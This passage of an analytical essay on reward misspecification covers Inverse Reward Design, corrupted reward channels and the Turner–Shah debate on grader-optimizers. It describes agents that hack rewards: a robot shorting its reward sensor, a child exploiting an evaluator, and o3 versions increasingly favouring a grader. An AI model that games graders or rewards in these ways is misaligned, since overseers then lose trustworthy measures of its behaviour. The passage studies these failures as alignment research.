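*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to hand-written reward functions. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass, dirt and targets in mind, and writes a reward that works well on maps containing only those. Later the robot meets lava, for which the reward is arbitrary, and if it takes the reward literally it may drive into the lava.

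Their robot treats the reward as an observation about what Alice wants. It assumes that Alice was more likely to write a reward if that reward leads to good behaviour on the training maps. For a proxy reward E and a true objective U, let V(U, E) be the average true value of what the robot does in training when it optimises E. Then

P(E | U) ∝ exp(β·V(U, E))

where β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule gives

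P(U | E) ∝ P(U)·exp(β·V(U, E)) / Z(U)

where Z(U) adds up the exponential over every reward that Alice could have written.

Lava never appears in training, so its true value affects neither V nor Z. If two objectives differ only in how they value lava, Alice's reward is no evidence for one over the other. The robot therefore learns a lot about the value of grass but nothing about the value of lava, and its uncertainty about each reflects this.

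A robot that is uncertain about its objective can still enter lava if it maximises expected utility. Suppose a shortcut crosses one square of lava and saves ten steps, each worth −1, and the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −100 or +100. The lava's expected value is zero, so the shortcut's expected utility is 10 higher than the detour's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average discards the uncertainty they worked to obtain. Their robot instead samples a set of possible objectives from P(U | E) and picks the route with the highest worst-case utility across them.

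A better prior could have the same effect. If the prior gave unfamiliar ground a 20% chance of being worth −100 and otherwise treated it as harmless, its expected value would be −20 and the robot would take the detour without the worst-case rule. The rule makes up for a prior that treats unknown things as equally likely to be very good or very bad. It also makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava.

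The rule also needs a reference point. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, it moves only when moving is better under every objective in the set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and found that the average behaviour from training worked best, which they attributed to the similarity of their training and test maps.

In their simulations, lava made up 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. Robots that used this inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that optimised the reward as written. The method also helped in a version with two sensors that had always agreed in training. On the test map, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot couldn't infer which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

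The method worked reliably when the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, and nearly as well when it had only raw measurements and no indicator for lava. All methods did much worse when a classifier first had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label some lava as a target.

These are small maps with simple rewards, and the inference needs information that is hard to get in other settings. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption that the proxy, the set of proxies the designer chose from, and the agent's behaviour under each one are known. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the true objective, or something close to it, must be among those the robot considers possible. Their model of Alice's mistakes is also simple, and they leave systematic mistakes to future work. They expect asking the designer further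 questions to matter more than caution.

### Rewards that the agent's situation corrupts

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may be false in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

Their impossibility result is a form of the identification argument. If the true reward and the corruption can be anything at all, every environment has a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is false. Since any true reward the agent gains in one environment is lost in the other, they prove that every agent's worst-case regret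 is at least half of the largest possible regret.

A more surprising theorem shows that the result can still be bad when the problem is much easier. It assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, that high rewards are common, and that at most two states are corrupt. The Bayesian agent maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence.

In an example with ten states, the possible rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that its beliefs favour. But the same observations also fit an environment in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. The assumptions allow this environment because only two of its states are corrupt. The agent behaves the same way there, so it loses 0.9 at every step for ever.

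This is consistent with the result about posterior means. The agent does as well as possible on average over the environments it considers likely, while the theorem concerns the worst environment the assumptions allow. An agent with a good prior would rarely meet that environment. But experience can't correct a wrong prior, because the agent never gets evidence about which states are corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues say the difficulty arises because an ordinary reinforcement learner discovers a state's reward only by being in that state. If the shower produces a false reward, nothing the robot observes elsewhere contradicts it. They propose giving the robot feedback about states it isn't in, which they call decoupled feedback. The robot might watch a supervisor, read stories about how people behave, or receive a careful human judgement of another situation.

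Their smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

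With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt. More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. If the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret per step then falls to zero. When more than 2q states report on a reward, at most q of the reports are false, so the majority is right.

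The majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the report. If people overrate confident answers, they do so wherever the agent is, so every report contains the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken human evaluations probably need different assumptions. Ensembles of reward models are also vulnerable to shared errors.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

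All these methods depend on a prior and a model of the evaluator's errors, and either may be wrong. A rough model can still be enough. Suppose an agent knows that s inflates Gans's scores but estimates the weight of s at 0.2 instead of 0.4. It then estimates the three outputs at about 0.97, 0.70 and 0.73. The estimate for output 3 is far too high, but the agent still picks output 1. Since output 3 leads by only 0.02 in Gans's scores, any assumed weight above 0.025 gives the right choice.

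With the assumed weight of 0.2, the agent overrates every option by s/3, so the mistake matters more when the search reaches options with larger s. If the agent could build an option with s = 10 and no true value, it would estimate that option's value at about 3.3, more than three times its estimate for the best ordinary output.

The agent's own estimate M of the true objective U is then a second evaluator with its own error, M − U, and choosing the option with the highest M favours options where that error is large. By treating the score as evidence about U, the agent corrects for the errors it understands. A hard enough search can still find the errors it doesn't understand, even though the agent is aiming at U.

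### Turner's argument against grader-optimization

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that many proposals make this worse by giving the agent the wrong aim. In these designs, an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Developers try to find a good enough grader, which people call outer alignment, and to make the actor want plans that the grader rates highly, which people call inner alignment. Turner calls an actor with this aim a grader-optimizer. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". The argument runs as follows:

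1. A grader-optimizer wants only high ratings.
2. For any grader that people can realistically build, some plans get extremely high ratings without doing what the grader is supposed to measure.
3. A capable enough grader-optimizer will find such plans and prefer them to honest ones.
4. So it won't achieve the intended goal, even if the developers gave it exactly the aim they meant to.
5. An agent can instead want the goal itself, and such an agent has no reason to look for those plans.
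6. So developers should try to build agents of that kind.

The first premise limits Turner's argument to agents that aim for a high rating. He doesn't object to using a grader in training. Developers might reward an AI whenever it touches a diamond, and the reward would shape its habits without having to become its aim. Nor is the argument about an agent that breaks into the grader and changes the ratings. For example, plans could be scored by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them after thinking about them for a while. Einstein is dead, so the agent can't bribe or threaten him. But an agent that wants the highest rating from a simulated Einstein would still look for a plan whose description misleads or overwhelms him.

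The second premise is an empirical bet. Turner is about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent. The difficulty arises just as much for making diamonds or planting flowers, so it doesn't come from the complexity of human values. Some graders are easy to secure, such as one that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else. Turner accepts this and limits the claim to cases where people want a plan they couldn't have specified themselves, which are the cases where they most need the AI.

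A thought experiment by Turner and Garrett Baker illustrates the remaining premises. A mother wants her child to work hard and behave well. She can make the child care about doing those things (value-child) or about what she would *evaluate* as doing them (evaluation-child). At first, the two behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously prefers plans that involve being near the gym, so he spends more time there and less on his work. When he is much cleverer, he works out that a strange pattern of chalk marks, combined with a tilt of the head, would make her rating jump from the usual 8 or 9 to 10 million. Value-child understands his mother just as well, but the trick doesn't interest him because it isn't hard work.

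### Wanting a high rating and using ratings

Value-child also rates plans. In Turner's account of the child's first day at school, his friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that he will daydream in mathematics if he stays, so he makes an excuse to leave. He compares the two plans and chooses the better one in order to work hard, and he would drop a plan if he found out that he had overrated it.

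One way to tell whether an agent is aiming at the goal or at the score is to ask whether it would want the plan with the highest possible rating. Someone who rates five ideas for an afternoon with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun would still be suspicious of a plan that sounded ten thousand times more fun than any other. Someone whose only goal was to find the plan they would rate as most fun would want the top-rated plan whatever it contained.

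Turner also argues that values can be imperfect in a way that graders can't. In Turner's view, a value consists of many small influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who likes sweets could stop salivating at the word "sweets" and still like them. A grader under attack from a capable actor, however, fails if it badly overrates a single plan. An agent can further protect its values by thinking about its own thinking. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that imagining a brilliant manipulator in detail would lead to fewer diamonds, and so avoid doing that.

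The agent can still make mistakes. A commenter imagines value-child reading popular neuroscience, deciding that surgery would make him more hardworking, and dying after a friend operates on him. Turner agrees that this could happen and that the plan is overrated. But value-child stumbled on it, whereas evaluation-child would search for overrated plans.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepts that an agent motivated by ratings will try to trick the grader, but objects that the argument assumes the agent's values are instilled correctly while the grader is flawed. People need an AI whose plans are strongly selected for being good, and information about what is good has to come from people. That information can go wrong in a grader-optimizer's grader, but it can also go wrong while people are instilling values in an agent. The result might be an almost-value-child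 who loves difficult work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse marks.

Shah's examples show how this could happen. Suppose an AI in training produces a picture of diamonds, and the developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. They may have taught it to want pictures. Or suppose the AI is rewarded while it thinks of diamonds as pretty, transparent rocks, and it later fills the universe with quartz. Either agent would optimise for the wrong thing as hard as a deliberately deceptive one, without believing that it was tricking anyone.

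Charles Foster, defending Turner's view in an exchange with Shah, argued that giving an agent the intended aim is enough if the agent has values. A grader-optimizer poses a second problem, because it also needs a grader that it can't exploit. Shah answered that both problems come from a deeper one, judging accurately what the AI is doing. Developers can't instil the right values unless they can tell real diamonds from pictures of them during training. If they can judge the AI's plans that well, they already have a good grader, and the second problem takes no extra work.

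Shah calls this argument loose and names its weak point. Judgement that is 80% of the way to being right might be enough to instil good values, while a grader that a capable agent is trying to fool might need to be more than 99% of the way. Turner's answer relies on this gap. To instil a value, developers have to judge what the AI did in training, until it is capable enough to look after its own values. To direct a grader-optimizer, they need a grader that is right about every plan the actor could think of. Similarly, an evaluator that is accurate along one search path is much easier to get than one that is accurate everywhere.

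Shah doubts that the need for judgement ends with training. Many people would harm themselves if they could edit their own brains, and an AI that makes itself more intelligent faces a similar risk. Besides rating finished plans, a good grader could read the reasoning behind them and refuse any plan that made the AI more capable without improving the grader to match. If a plan is to release a certain DNA sequence into a pond, the reasoning would show the sequence's purpose even if the sequence alone revealed nothing.

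The two also disagree about whether it helps to consider only a few plans. Turner notes that people seldom compare more than about three, rather than searching all possible plans. Shah replies that this leaves unexplained where the three plans came from. With Gans's outputs, an agent that draws three at random and takes the highest-scoring one gets output 3 about 6% of the time, with an average true value of 0.84. If a hidden process draws 100 outputs and passes on the three with the highest scores, the agent still compares only three, but it gets output 3 in 87% of cases and an average true value of 0.47. Considering only a few options is therefore safe only if nothing has already selected them for a high score, or perhaps if they resemble plans that have worked before, though Shah expects people to want novel plans eventually.

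Wei Dai, a commenter, challenged Turner with the example of humans, who have values of their own and consider few plans, yet regularly join cults or talk themselves into crazy ideologies, sometimes with no manipulator involved. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might reach such ideas as often as a society does. Turner responded by raising his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are, but maintained that an agent that seeks them out is in much more danger than one that tries to avoid them.

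### Are only static graders at fault?

Another critic thinks Turner's objections apply only to simple graders that never change, look only at consequences and face an enormous range of plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose a few and work as well as before, just as a person can lose one habit and still like sweets. The critic also argues that Turner's own design still has the conflict between actor and grader but leaves out the programmer. If an AI's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the AI will find strange ways of making "diamonds" that look like exploits to the programmer and good ideas to the AI.

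Turner answered the first point mainly by clarifying which agents count as grader-optimizers. The rating must be the main or only thing the agent optimises, so merely containing a grader isn't enough. Turner doesn't think that improving the grader along with the actor solves the problem, because the actor learns how the grader works and aims its plans at the weak points. The common claim that judging a plan is easier than inventing one may not hold when the inventor is trying to fool the judge.

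Turner denies that every difference in values leads to a search for errors. A child who likes mocha when a parent likes latte isn't looking for drinks the parent would hate. Turner agrees that an AI that cared about paperclips and not people would be disastrous, but attributes this to a conflict over resources rather than the optimizer's curse.

That distinction describes motives correctly, but it gives people less protection than it suggests. Anyone who chooses the option with the highest M from a large set will tend to choose one that M overrates, whatever their motive. Motive still matters, because an agent that wants U has a reason to search only among options it can judge well and to correct M when it learns of an error. An agent that wants a high M has a reason to do the opposite. But both advantages require the agent to suspect where M's errors are, so the well-meaning agent that has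 never heard of s still picks output 3.

### Where the two sides differ

By the end of their exchange, Foster accepted that giving an AI values wasn't obviously better than having it optimise for a grader's rating, only probably better on balance. Foster and Shah agreed that understanding a model's reasons for its decisions would help with either design. With that understanding, Foster would shape the AI's aims directly, since a grader-optimizer would need permanent restraint and would never want the restraint to work. Shah leaned the other way, because people don't yet know what they want an AI to value. A grader that is unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give its highest rating to a plan that helps people decide.

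The remaining disagreement is largely about two questions. One is how much harder it is to judge every plan a capable agent might invent than to judge what it does in training. The other is how errors in instilled values are distributed. Turner is right that values tolerate imperfection if most errors are like a missing habit, which leaves the agent still wanting diamonds. But if many are like wanting pictures of diamonds, Shah is right that a capable agent will turn a small mistake in training into a large loss.

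Turner expected that developers wouldn't end up with grader-optimizers, and Shah thought it likely that most systems in the near to medium term would have direct goals. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested sided more with the grader as training went on. This is evidence against both expectations, at least for training without safety measures, but it isn't decisive. The experiments don't show that the models were pure grader-optimizers, because they measured how much the models' behaviour depended on the grader's preferences and not whether the models cared about anything else.

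The result supports Turner's warning, because it shows that agents partly like evaluation-child exist and that the distinction can be measured. It also supports Shah's reply, because nobody had designed o3 to care about its grader. Developers trying to produce a value-child with rewards may get something closer to an evaluation-child.

Other models look more like value-child. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 kept reporting faulty tests after seeing its teammates' cheats accepted. But a model aiming for high ratings might have done the same if it suspected a hidden check. To test Turner's central claim, researchers would need two equally capable models with different aims, and would let both search increasingly hard with the same flawed estimate of U. If Turner is right, the true value achieved by the model that aims at the goal should hold up for longer.
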